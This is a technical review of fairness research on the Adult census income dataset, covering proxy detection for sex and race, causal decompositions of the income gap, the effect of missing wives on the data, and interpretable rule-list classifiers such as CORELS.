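The table lists every value the test flags on Adult, plus two well-known values it does not flag. The Bayes factors come from the cautious estimates, and a value needs a Bayes factor of at least 19 to be flagged.

| Group | Value | People | Share in group | Bayes factor | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Husband | 19,716 | 100.0% | 2,502 | Yes |
| Men | Married-civ-spouse | 22,379 | 88.9% | 3.8 | No |
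| Women | Wife | 2,331 | 99.9% | 667 | Yes |
| Women | Private household service | 242 | 94.2% | 21 | Yes |
| Black | Haiti | 75 | 96.0% | 94 | Yes |
| Black | Jamaica | 106 | 92.5% | 65 | Yes |
| Black | Unmarried | 5,125 | 22.3% | 2.6 | No |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | China | 122 | 97.5% | 519 | Yes |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Vietnam | 86 | 97.7% | 464 | Yes |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Philippines | 295 | 94.6% | 362 | Yes |
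| Asian or Pacific Islander | "South" | 115 | 95.7% | 342 | Yes |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Taiwan | 65 | 93.8% | 218 | Yes |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | India | 151 | 82.1% | 102 | Yes |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | "Hong" | 30 | 83.3% | 73 | Yes |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Thailand | 30 | 83.3% | 73 | Yes |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Japan | 92 | 57.6% | 30 | Yes |
| Other | Ecuador | 45 | 26.7% | 25 | Yes |
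| Other | Dominican Republic | 103 | 20.4% | 20 | Yes |

("Hong" is Hong Kong, and "South" is probably South Korea.)

For sex, "Husband" and "Wife" are far above the threshold. Private household service, an occupation that includes maids and nannies, passes by less than a percentage point. Women make up 94.2% of the 242 people in it, but the cautious estimate, which allows for the small sample, is 91.3%.

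"Married-civ-spouse" (married to a civilian and living together) is the most common marital status in Adult. Of the people with this status, 89% are male, well below the 97.5% the test requires for men. In a full sample of married couples the share would be close to half, so nearly all of this signal comes from wives missing from the dataset. Weerts and colleagues warn that a feature can be a proxy in one dataset without being one in the wider population, and marital status in Adult is a clear example.

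This result also depends on the choice of B. At B = 3, which Sharma uses in a different experiment, the threshold for men would be 85.8% and "Married-civ-spouse" would exceed it. Sharma lets the organization that runs the test choose B. A lender that demands stronger evidence can keep more of its features, so commercial interest could influence the choice. The Adult figures are easy to check because the data is public, and the numbers of husbands and wives match those of Weerts and colleagues.

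For race, every flagged value is a country of birth, and the 13 countries together account for about 1,300 people, or 2.7% of the data. The flagged Asian countries cover nearly three-fifths of the Asian or Pacific Islander category (about 880 of roughly 1,500 people). Haiti and Jamaica cover less than 4% of Black people (about 170 of roughly 4,700), because most Black people in Adult were born in the United States. The flagged values for "Other" are weak markers in absolute terms, since about three-quarters or more of the people from Ecuador and the Dominican Republic are in a different category.

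No value is flagged for White people. They make up 85.5% of the data, so almost everyone with a given value would have to be White for it to multiply the odds by 19. People born in the United States are 87.8% White, only slightly above average. Because the estimate is cautious, even a value held only by White people would not be flagged unless more than 200 people had it. American Indians have no flagged value either, despite their low threshold. Nearly all of them were born in the United States, but so were 90% of the people in the data.

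"Unmarried" in the relationship column is a weak signal that a person is Black. Black people make up 22.3% of those with this value, which is more than twice their overall share but below the 66.8% threshold. A rule that uses the value would affect Black people disproportionately, though guessing from it alone that a person is Black would usually be wrong.

Mutual information can rank values misleadingly because it does not distinguish evidence for membership in a group from evidence against it. "Husband", for example, has the same score for men as for women. For Asian people and Pacific Islanders, the value with the highest score is "United-States", at 0.035, compared with 0.019 for the Philippines. Being born in the United States is evidence against belonging to this group, and the value scores highly partly because so many people have it.

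The test flags no value of education and no level of capital gain for any group. This is consistent with education's low mutual information with both sex and race. The result is less informative for capital gains, because 92% of people have none. If the test used ten bands of equal size, as it did in the simulations, everyone with a gain would fit in a single band, and the test could miss a particular amount that was common in only one group. Neither measure of proxy capacity can show whether education and capital gains are legitimate predictors of income.

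### Combinations of features

Features that don't reveal a person's group individually can still reveal it in combination. Weerts and colleagues call such a set a *complex proxy* and give the example of a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Many of its graduates are women, so attendance alone does not reveal sex, and neither does age. But everyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man.

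Weaker clues can also add up, because the Bayes factors of two features multiply if the features are independent within each sex. In Adult, "Unmarried" is about 6.6 times as common among women as among men, well short of 19. A second, independent clue that is three times as common among women would raise the combined factor to 19.8. About 91% of people with both values would then be women, just above the threshold.

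Sharma acknowledges that the test cannot detect such combinations. Checking them all is impractical, because their number grows very quickly with the number of features, and some would pass any threshold by chance. It is easier to train a model to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other columns and see how well it does.

### Predicting sex and race from all the other columns

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed using joint prediction to check a dataset without seeing the classifier trained on it. They argued that if nobody can predict sex from the other features, no classifier that uses only those features can treat men and women very differently.

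They measure prediction by the *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates for the two groups:

BER = [ P(guess "woman" | man) + P(guess "man" | woman) ] / 2

Ordinary accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. Always guessing "man" is right for 67% of the people in Adult, but its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Feldman and colleagues link this measure to the 80% rule, a US guideline on hiring that treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Suppose a classifier selects a share β of women and a larger share α of men. If we guess that everyone it selects is a man and everyone else is a woman, the balanced error rate of our guesses is (1 + β − α) / 2. At the limit of the rule, α is 1.25β and the error rate is 1/2 − β/8. A classifier that breaks the rule with the same β selects a larger share of men,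 so the error rate is lower. If the best prediction of sex from a set of features has an error rate above 1/2 − β/8, no classifier using those features can break the rule while selecting a share β of women.

Adult is far from safe by this standard. For a classifier that selects 11% of women, the share of women who have high incomes, the limit is a balanced error rate of 48.6%. Guessing "man" for husbands and "woman" for everyone else has a balanced error rate of only 20%, because it is right for all but one of the women and for 60% of the men.

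Feldman and colleagues' experiments on Adult left out the strongest proxies for sex. Their data repair method works only on values with a natural order, so they removed all unordered categories, including relationship, marital status and occupation. The experiments therefore do not show how much the full set of features reveals.

Later studies kept them, and their results for sex are close to one another. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) reports 84% accuracy for a linear model that also had the income label. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) reports 85% for a neural network trained on a fifth of the records. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022), a random forest with the income label reached 81%, averaged over 100 runs. Its training gave extra weight to the smaller group, which probably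 lowered its overall accuracy somewhat.

Guessing the more common sex for each value of the relationship column is right 77% of the time, so the other columns raise accuracy by at most eight percentage points. They help most with people who are neither husbands nor wives, whose sex the relationship column does not directly reveal. A model that is right 85% of the time overall, and makes almost no mistakes about husbands and wives, must be right about 73% of the time for everyone else. Guessing would be right only about half the time for this group, because nearly half of them are men.

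Making a classifier fair can make it easier to infer people's sex. In the 2022 study, an attacker knows everything about the people in a classifier's training data except their sex, and also knows that the classifier has almost no demographic parity gap. The attacker first guesses each person's sex. If the guesses imply a gap, some of them must be wrong, so the attacker reverses the least certain ones until the gap disappears. On Adult, this raised the accuracy of the guesses from 81% to 86%.

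The evidence is much weaker for race. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* reports 90% accuracy in predicting race and treats this as a sign that the other columns identify racial groups. But its version of Adult includes only White and Black people, and about 90% of them are White, so always guessing "White" would score about the same. The figure does not show that the model learned anything about race, and a balanced error rate would have been more informative.

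Guessing race from country of birth would raise accuracy over all five categories by at most about two percentage points, from 85.5% to under 88%, if one guessed "Asian or Pacific Islander" for people from the nine flagged Asian countries, "Black" for people from Haiti and Jamaica, and "White" for everyone else. A good model could do somewhat better by adding weak clues such as "Unmarried", but none of these studies measures by how much.

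### A network of dependencies

Le Quy and colleagues took a different approach and drew a map of how the columns depend on one another. Their map is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the columns without forming a loop. A column's *parents* are the columns with arrows pointing to it. The network describes the whole dataset as a product of simpler probabilities, one for each column given its parents:

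P(X₁, X₂, …, X_d) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(X_d | parents of X_d)

A program searches for the set of arrows that makes the observed data most probable, with a penalty for complexity to keep it from connecting every variable to every other. Le Quy and colleagues also required that no arrow leave the income label.

In the network for Adult, sex has direct links to education, weekly hours and race, and many arrows leave relationship and age. The network can suggest which columns to examine together. Unlike a list of pairwise scores, it also shows which columns add no information about a given column once that column's parents are known.

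A link does not show how strongly two features are related, though, because with 45,222 records even a weak dependence can outweigh the penalty. Weerts and colleagues found that education removes less than 1% of the uncertainty about sex, although Le Quy and colleagues read a direct link as a sign of strong correlation. Le Quy and colleagues also point out that men outnumber women at least five to one among highly educated people with high incomes. The ratio is about the same among all high earners in Adult, so it is weak evidence about education in particular.

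The arrows also do not show causation. The network has an arrow from sex to race, but a person's sex does not influence their race. For two columns on their own, P(sex) × P(race | sex) equals P(race) × P(sex | race), so an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. The dependence between sex and race may largely be a product of the missing wives. The network does not establish a strong link between the two. Such a link would be needed to support Le Quy and colleagues' suggestion, based on this arrow, that a classifier made fair by sex would also be fair by race.

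Le Quy and colleagues used coarse categories to keep the search manageable, but this also limits what we can learn from the network. They reduced relationship to "married" or "other", which combines husbands and wives and removes the clearest marker of sex in the dataset. Based on the counts from Weerts and colleagues, this merger cuts the mutual information between relationship and sex from 0.27 to about 0.10.

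## Do marital status, education and capital gains stand in for sex and race, or predict income in their own right?

Marital status, education and capital gains all help predict income within each sex, so none of them merely stands in for sex. Education accounts for very little of the income gap between men and women in Adult. Marital status accounts for nearly all of it, but largely because most working wives are missing from the data.

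A feature can play three roles, often more than one at once. It can reveal a person's group, as "Husband" reveals sex. It can be a mediator, meaning that sex or race affects income through it. For example, if being a woman leads someone to work fewer hours, and fewer hours lower her income, then hours are a mediator. A feature can also predict income within each group, so that it would be useful even in a dataset of only women. Proxy capacity measures only how well a feature reveals the group.

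### The Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy

Sharma describes a definition from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that depends on prediction within groups. A feature X is a proxy for a group Z if X is associated with Z and predicts the outcome Y only through that association:

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z)

Under this definition, a proxy does not help predict income once a person's group is known. A column of first names might come close, because names usually reveal sex but probably don't help much in predicting which women earn more than others. A feature that helps predict income within the groups is not a proxy, however well it reveals the group.

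The table shows the results of this test for marriage and education, using the share of people with incomes above $50,000. The education figures come from *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), which gives counts for a random half of the Adult dataset.

| People | Women above $50,000 | Men above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wives and husbands | 47.5% | 45% |
| Everyone else | 5% | about 8% |
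| Academic associate degree or higher | 24% | 54% |
| Less education | 6% | 20% |
| All | 11% | 30% |

Marital status and education both predict income strongly within each sex, so neither is a proxy for sex under the Federal Reserve's definition. The same is true of capital gains, since everyone in the training file with a gain of $15,024 or $99,999 (the cap) has an income above $50,000, whatever their sex or race. This may reflect how the Census Bureau simulated the gains more than anything about the people.

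The evidence for race is weaker, because the published counts do not break down marriage or education by race. But White people make up 91% of the high earners, so the other groups alone cannot produce differences this large. Even if every high earner who was not White were in the better-educated group, at least 37% of the White people in that group would earn above $50,000, compared with 25% of all White people. The same reasoning gives at least 40% for married White people. It does not work for the smaller groups, because they have too few high earners to affect the totals much.

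Under this definition, "Husband" is not a proxy for sex, even though it identifies men almost without error, because husbands have incomes above $50,000 far more often than other men. Sharma objects that the definition makes a feature's status depend on the outcome being predicted and ignores how strongly the feature reveals the group. Both objections seem right if the concern is that a model could treat the sexes differently, because a model can use "Husband" both to predict income among men and, in effect, to identify men. The definition is more useful for deciding whether removing a feature would discard information about income.

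### Do married women really earn more than married men?

In Adult, wives earn more than $50,000 slightly more often than husbands do. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) similarly reports 1.2% "favoritism" toward married women, but 20.2% discrimination against other women. The 20.2% figure is much larger than the gap of about three percentage points between unmarried women and unmarried men, so the paper probably compared those women with a group of men that included husbands.

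Married women may have been paid less than married men despite the near-equality of husbands and wives in Adult. Most working wives are missing from the dataset, and those who remain may be unusually well paid. The label also probably records a couple's combined income, which would hide any gap between what the spouses earned.

Methods based on which values occur together can give the opposite impression. *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) clusters the feature values in Adult, grouping "Wife" with low income, "Female" and "Never-married", and "Husband" with high income, "Male" and bachelor's degrees. Nearly half of wives have high incomes, so "Wife" is presumably in the low-income cluster because it occurs with "Female".

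### Where the gaps are widest

Two groups can differ more in parts of a dataset than in the whole. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program, FairTest, that searches for such parts. It works like a decision-tree learner, but at each step it chooses the split that most strengthens the association between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. It then tests the resulting subgroups on records it did not use in the search and corrects for the number of tests. On Adult it found 108 candidate subgroups, of which 57 were statistically significant, and it reported 10. The table gives those that Tramèr and colleagues published.

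| Subgroup | People | Share above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **By race** | | |
| Everyone | 24,421 | Black 12%, White 25%, Asian 27% |
| Aged 42 or under, working up to 55 hours | 14,477 | Black 7%, White 17%, Asian 21% |
| The same, in federal jobs | 341 | Black 9%, White 37%, Asian 29% |
| **By sex** | | |
| Everyone | 24,421 | Women 11%, men 30% |
| Aged 47 or over, education levels 9 to 11 | 1,371 | Women 12%, men 44% |
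| Education level 12 or higher | 6,791 | Women 24%, men 54% |

The share of people earning above $50,000 is 13 percentage points higher among White people than Black people overall, and 28 points higher among younger federal employees. The 28-point gap is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the group includes only 68 Black people, six of whom earn above $50,000.

Tramèr and colleagues were surprised to find such a large gap between men and women with more education. The share earning more than $50,000 differs by 30 percentage points in this group, compared with 19 overall. But the ratio is smaller, with men 2.3 times as likely as women to earn that much, compared with 2.8 times overall. Tramèr and colleagues also describe the education levels as years of schooling, but the numbers are Adult's codes, and levels 9 to 11 run from a high school diploma to a vocational associate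 degree.

FairTest reports a subgroup only if its gap is stronger than the gap in the larger groups that contain it. It therefore would not list a split by marriage, which makes the gap in Adult nearly disappear. Most of the older men in the table are probably husbands, but few of the women can be wives, because Adult contains so few wives. The 32-point gap among older people may thus be mostly a difference between married and unmarried people. FairTest can account for such explanations if the user specifies them, but the published results for Adult do not.

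### Splitting the gap into explained and unexplained parts

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, proposed a way to calculate how much of a gap between groups a feature explains. Their example is a university with two programs. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine and 200 to computer science, and for 1,000 men the numbers are reversed. Medicine accepts 15% of female applicants and 25% of male applicants, and computer science accepts 35% and 45%. Overall, the university accepts 19% of the women and 41% of the men, a gap of 22 points.

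Part of this gap exists because more women apply to the program that is harder to enter. To measure that part, one has to decide what each program's acceptance rate would have been without bias. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the average of the rates for men and women, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At these rates, 24% of the women and 36% of the men would get in, so the choice of program explains 12 points of the gap and leaves 10 unexplained.

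For a feature e with values e₁, e₂ and so on, and with "+" for a favorable outcome, the formulas are:

P*(+ | eᵢ) = [ P(+ | eᵢ, men) + P(+ | eᵢ, women) ] / 2

Explained gap = Σ [ P(eᵢ | men) − P(eᵢ | women) ] × P*(+ | eᵢ)

The unexplained gap is the demographic parity gap in the data minus the explained gap. Žliobaitė and colleagues call it "bad discrimination".

Žliobaitė and colleagues base the simple average on a model of bias in which decision-makers score everyone fairly, then add a fixed amount to men's scores and subtract the same amount from women's. This changes the outcome only for people near the threshold, and they assume that the share of men it helps is about equal to the share of women it harms. Another option is to use each program's actual overall acceptance rate (17% for medicine and 43% for computer science), which would make the explained part 15.6 points instead of 12.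 They reject this because the bias against women lowers the overall rate of any program that many women choose, which makes the program look more selective than it is.

In their experiments they used a sample of 15,696 records from Adult and treated each feature in turn as the explanation. Race explained none of the gap between men and women. Relationship and marital status explained most of it, and age and working hours explained some. They published these results as charts, but the rates given earlier are enough to calculate two of the figures:

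- **Marriage.** About 60% of men and 14% of women are husbands or wives. The averaged income rates are 46% for married people and 6.5% for others, so marriage explains about 18 of the 19 points.
- **Education.** About 29% of men and 26% of women have an academic associate degree or more. The averaged rates are 39% for them and 13% for others, so education explains less than one point.

A feature can explain an income gap between two groups only if it predicts income and differs between the groups. Education predicts income well, but men and women in Adult have similar levels of it, so it explains almost none of the income gap between them.

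Žliobaitė and colleagues motivate their method with a table that lists women in Adult as working 36.4 hours a week and earning $10,900 a year, and men as working 42.4 hours and earning $30,400. The incomes are a mistake. Adult contains no income amounts, and 10.9 and 30.4 are the percentages of women and men who earn more than $50,000. This mistake does not affect the point about hours.

The formula cannot determine which features should count as explanations, so Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that choice to the law or to experts. They doubt that "husband" and "wife" are acceptable, because the words reveal a person's sex. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* rejects the relationship feature as an explanation but allows working hours. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) accepts education, occupation, working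 hours and private employment, but not marriage.

Another difficulty is that when enough features are used together as explanations, almost every person is unique, so there is nobody to compare them with and the unexplained gap disappears. Žliobaitė and colleagues avoided this by sorting people with similar features into 5 to 16 groups. They left out relationship, marital status and occupation because these are closely linked to sex.

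### Tracing the effect of sex through marriage

Researchers who use causal graphs divide the same gap by the routes along which sex might affect income. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, distinguished two kinds of path in Adult:

- sex → income
- sex → marital status → income, including paths that pass through other features on the way

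The researchers reduced every feature to two values to keep the calculation manageable. A standard program then built the graph by testing which features are independent of each other once others are known. The researchers set the order of the features in the graph, with sex, age, race and native country first, education and marital status second, and everything else last.

They define the effect along a path by a hypothetical change. For the direct path, they ask how much more often women would be above $50,000 if the income process treated them as men while everything else about them stayed the same. The answer was 2.5 percentage points. For marital status, they ask what would happen if women had the marital status they would have had as men, and the answer was 17.5 points. They took five points as the threshold for discrimination, a figure they attribute to British legislation of 1975,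 and concluded that Adult contains no direct discrimination but significant indirect discrimination against women. (They report 65,123 records, which is exactly the full dataset with the test records counted twice.)

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, also define discrimination as an effect along paths that one considers unacceptable. They cite a US appeals court, which asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". With a single mediator M, such as marriage, and no other background features, their formula for the direct effect is:

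Direct effect = Σ [ P(+ | men, M) − P(+ | women, M) ] × P(M | women)

The rest of the gap is the indirect effect. The rates for husbands, wives and everyone else give a direct effect of (0.45 − 0.475) × 0.14 + (0.08 − 0.05) × 0.86, or about 2 points, and an indirect effect of about 17 points. These figures are close to those of Zhang and colleagues, so their result does not depend much on the details of their graph. The figures should not match exactly, because Zhang and colleagues define the indirect effect using women's income rates instead of men's, which would give nearly 20 points here.

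In their own analysis of Adult, Nabi and Shpitser treated both the direct path from sex to income and the paths through marital status as unacceptable. They found that women's odds of a high income would more than triple if these effects worked for them as they do for men. Men's odds in the raw data are about 3.5 times women's, so they counted nearly the whole gap as discrimination. When they trained a model without these effects, its accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, which is worse than always predicting "not above". They would not necessarily see this as a failure, because the model makes predictions for a hypothetical fair world but is scored on labels from the actual one.

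Nabi and Shpitser disagree with Zhang and colleagues about what to do when a feature that sex influences lies on both an acceptable path and an unacceptable one, so the data cannot separate the two. Zhang and colleagues cut the connections that might carry discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser reply that nobody can know they have removed an effect they cannot measure, and that it is better to wait for a sounder method than to apply a wrong correction.

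The 17 or 18 points are nearly the same in all these calculations, but whether they count as discrimination depends on a judgment about marriage that the data did not settle. Under the method of Žliobaitė and colleagues, they are the explained part of the gap if one accepts marriage as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues call them discrimination because they decided beforehand that marital status could not justify a difference in income.

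### What the missing wives do to these results

The causal analyses assume that the men and women in the data are comparable, like the two arms of a randomized trial. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) explain in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that this follows from treating sex as having no causes in the graph and the unmeasured influences on each feature as independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the men in the data would on average look like the women if they had been born female.

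This assumption is roughly plausible for a whole population, since sex at birth is close to random. But Fawkes and colleagues show that it holds in a selected group only if changing a person's sex would multiply their chance of selection by the same factor, whatever their other traits. Like Nabi and Shpitser, Silvia Chiappa treated the path through marital status as unfair in her 2019 analysis of Adult. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that neither analysis meets the conditions its method needs. They leave race out of their argument because the comparison with a randomized trial is even less plausible for race.

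The filter on adjusted gross income severely violates the condition. A working wife had perhaps a one-in-six chance of staying in Adult, while most working husbands and unmarried women stayed. Changing a person's sex would therefore greatly alter their chance of selection if they were married, but hardly at all if they were unmarried.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that the missing wives were back in the data, so that half of the women were wives. Their labels would depend on whether the label records the couple's income or the individual's. If it records the couple's, wives would be above $50,000 about as often as husbands. If it records the individual's, most of the missing wives would probably be below $50,000, and the table uses an assumed rate of 10% above it. The two effects come from Nabi and Shpitser's formula.

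| Data | Women above $50,000 | Gap, in points | Through marriage | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult as it is | 11% | 19.2 | 17.0 | 2.2 |
| Missing wives restored, labels by couple | 25% | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Missing wives restored, labels by individual | 11% | 19.7 | 3.8 | 15.9 |

The effect through marriage falls from 17 points to about 4 in both cases, because men and women would then be married at similar rates. Most of the gap disappears if the labels belong to couples. If they belong to individuals, the gap remains but becomes mostly direct, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues concluded. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the large effect through marital status is mainly a product of the filter, so it should not be taken as a finding about American workers.

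### Are explained differences acceptable?

Žliobaitė and colleagues argue that some differences between groups are legitimate and that removing them causes a new injustice. If men work more hours than women and a classifier must assign both sexes the same average salary, it has to assign men a lower salary than women for the same hours. On Adult, they found that methods that force the total gap between men and women to zero reverse it among people with the same marital status.

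The opposing view is that the variables used to explain the income gap may themselves be products of discrimination. *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder* (2023) reuses the graph of Zhang and colleagues but treats education, working hours, occupation and marital status as visible signs of a hidden "stereotype" through which sex affects income. On this view, subtracting the part of the gap that hours explain leaves some of the discrimination uncounted. Žliobaitė and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all the discrimination in the original data acts directly through sex.

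An appendix to *A Model of Selective Advantage for the Efficient Inference of Cancer Clonal Evolution* (2016) finds that education and managerial jobs largely explain the income advantage of married men in Adult. It adds that a discrimination claim would be hard to bring if the law accepted these factors as grounds for the difference.

Whether working hours can justify the income gap between men and women depends largely on whose conduct is in question. An employer who pays everyone the same hourly wage can reasonably point to hours when asked why women earn less in total. But hours don't settle whether women have an equal chance of a high income, since women may work fewer hours because they care for children or cannot find full-time jobs. Nabi and Shpitser similarly hold that which causal paths are acceptable depends on the domain. For example, a fitness test may be a fair requirement for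 a construction job but not for an accounting job.

Adult cannot resolve this disagreement because it has no columns for children, childcare or the hours a person wanted to work. The disagreement matters little for education and sex, since education explains less than one point of the sex gap. It could matter more for education and race, but none of these studies breaks down the racial gaps in Adult this way.

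### Marital status in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from basing credit decisions on marital status, sex or race. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. Lenders may still ask about marital status for some purposes, such as establishing their rights over a couple's jointly owned property.

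In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, proposed to end liability under it for disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than another. The change would affect claims about features like education, which are not on the list but can still disadvantage a group. Marital status would stay on the list, which Congress wrote into the act.

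A US lender therefore could not use a rule such as "if married, approve", even if marriage predicted repayment equally well for men and women. Marital status is itself a sensitive attribute in lending, whether or not it is also a proxy for sex.

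## What rules do interpretable classifiers learn from Adult?

Most interpretable classifiers trained on Adult learn some version of the same three rules. They predict an income above $50,000 for people with a large capital gain, below $50,000 for unmarried people, and above $50,000 for better-educated married people. Most of the interpretable models published for Adult use marital status, which US lenders may not base decisions on.

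### How CORELS learns a rule list

CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS, searches for the best rule list and can prove that it has found it. Earlier programs mostly built lists greedily, one rule at a time, and nobody could tell how far those lists were from the best one (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, 2017). In *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues ran on Adult a variant of CORELS that can also limit the gaps between groups.

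CORELS accepts only yes-or-no conditions, so Aïvodji and colleagues first divided the numeric columns into ranges. They chose the cut points using a third of the records and a method that adds a cut only if it separates high incomes from low ones well enough to justify the extra complexity. They then applied the resulting ranges, such as "capital gain of $5,119 or more" and "age 36 to 61", to the other 30,300 records.

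Aïvodji and colleagues next collected candidate conditions, including every category and range, the negation of each, and every pair of conditions that at least 10% of people match. They deliberately kept sex out of the rules. This left 144 candidates.

CORELS then looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. Aïvodji and colleagues set it to 0.001, so an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects the predictions for at least 0.1% of the records, or about 30 people. Each rule captures the people who match it and no earlier rule, and predicts whichever label is more common among them, so the program does not have to search over predictions.

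Even so, 144 conditions can form about 58 billion different lists of five rules. CORELS avoids checking them all by building lists from the top and calculating, for each unfinished list, a value that no completion can beat:

b = share of records that the rules so far misclassify + λ × number of rules so far

Later rules apply only to people the earlier rules did not capture, so they cannot correct earlier mistakes. If b is higher than the R of the best complete list found so far, the program can discard the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.

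Suppose the best list found so far for Adult has five rules and misclassifies 17.1% of people, so R is 0.176. Only about 45% of married people have high incomes, so a list that begins with "if married" predicts "not above" for them, and this first rule misclassifies about 20% of the whole dataset. Its b is about 0.205, which exceeds R, so CORELS can discard some 400 million five-rule lists at once. A first rule of "if unmarried" also predicts "not above" but misclassifies only 3.5% of the dataset, so CORELS continues searching the lists that begin with it.

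CORELS uses other bounds to rule out more lists. In an optimal list, every rule must correctly classify at least a share λ of all records. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they capture the same people, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. When people have identical features but different labels, every model must get some of them wrong, so CORELS adds those errors to the bound.

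When no unfinished list remains, the search ends and the best list found is proven optimal for the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. On the datasets Angelino and colleagues tested, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes. Aïvodji and colleagues stopped the search on Adult if it reached four million unfinished lists, not many more than the 2.9 million possible lists of up to three rules. Their published lists may therefore not be the best possible with the 144 conditions.

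### How other readable models differ

Greedy tree programs, such as the widely used CART, never reconsider a question once they have chosen it. This is fast, but a question that looks second-best at the root might have led to a better tree. Programs for optimal sparse trees search over whole trees, usually weighing errors against size as CORELS does. Searching over trees is harder than searching over rule lists because there are many more trees than rule lists of a given depth. *Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues, 2021) reviews several approaches, including integer programming, where the unknowns are whole numbers, and dynamic programming, which solves small parts of the problem and combines the answers.

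Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, build rule sets without listing candidate rules in advance. They limit the total complexity, counting one for each rule and one for each condition, and minimize

high earners whom no rule matches + total number of rules that match other people

A person earning below $50,000 who matches three rules counts as three errors, because correcting the prediction would mean removing all three. The program starts with a few rules and solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which it can select a fraction of a rule. The solution gives each high earner a weight, which is larger for those the current rules cover badly. The program then searches for a new rule that has few conditions and matches many high earners with large weights but few other people. It adds this rule and repeats these steps until no new rule would help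 or time runs out.

This way of counting errors is also much faster to optimize than accuracy itself. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) compares the two on Adult, using the same candidate rules for each. Solving took an average of 1.9 seconds with the substitute count and 278.5 seconds with the actual error count, and test accuracy was 82.8% in both cases.

Additive models do not use if-then rules. They give each feature a separate function and add up the results:

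score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours) + …

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits each function with many small trees. A reader can plot each function as a curve and see, for example, how the score changes with age. An extended version adds functions of two features at once. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that these functions are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. The extended EBM's default setting also allows five pairs per feature, which would add 70 plots for Adult's 14 columns.

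### Reading the published models

When Aïvodji and colleagues set no fairness requirement, their program found this rule list, which is 82.9% accurate:

1. If capital gain is $5,119 or more, predict "above".
2. Otherwise, if the person is single, predict "not above".
3. Otherwise, if the person works for a private employer and has a bachelor's degree, predict "above".
4. Otherwise, if the person has a master's degree or doctorate, predict "above".
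5. Otherwise, if capital loss is between $1,882 and $1,978, predict "above".
6. Otherwise, predict "not above".

The first rule can apply to at most 8% of people, since everyone else has no capital gain. The second rule covers more than half of the dataset ("single" presumably means anyone not currently married). It makes the same prediction as the last line, but it is needed to keep unmarried people with degrees from reaching the rules that would classify them as earning more than $50,000.

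Everyone who reaches the third rule is married. The list predicts that a married person with a bachelor's degree earns more than $50,000 in a private company but not in a government office. It correctly classifies the first two people in the data file as earning $50,000 or less. The clerk is single, and Adult does not count the self-employed manager as privately employed, although his low income is probably due to his short hours instead.

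The fourth rule leaves out graduates of professional schools, such as doctors and lawyers. Adult puts them in a separate category, so the list classifies a married lawyer without capital gains or losses as "not above". Another list from the same experiment includes them, which suggests that the capped search missed an improvement here. The fifth rule treats a loss of $1,900 as a sign of high income, but not a loss of $1,800. Such a narrow range is hard to explain as a fact about investors, and probably reflects the amounts that the Census Bureau assigned to people.

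*A small tree.* A rule list is equivalent to a comb-shaped decision tree, as *Fairwashing* (2019) points out. The list that includes professional schools has one condition per rule, so it is easy to write as a tree:

- Is capital gain above $5,119? If yes, "above". If no:
  - Is the person single? If yes, "not above". If no:
    - Is capital loss between $1,882 and $1,978? If yes, "above". If no:
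      - Does the person have a master's degree or doctorate? If yes, "above". If no:
        - Does the person have a professional degree? If yes, "above". If no, "not above".

The tree has six leaves and an accuracy of 82.8%. It does not test for a bachelor's degree, but is only 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the previous list. Aïvodji and colleagues learned it under a fairness requirement on false positives.

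*A rule set.* *SOAR* (2020) learns one set of rules for each class:

| Rules for "above" | Rules for "not above" |
|---|---|
| Married, living with a civilian spouse | High school diploma as highest education |
| Professional degree | Own child of the householder |
| Master's degree, male, no capital loss, born in the United States | Occupation "Other-service" |
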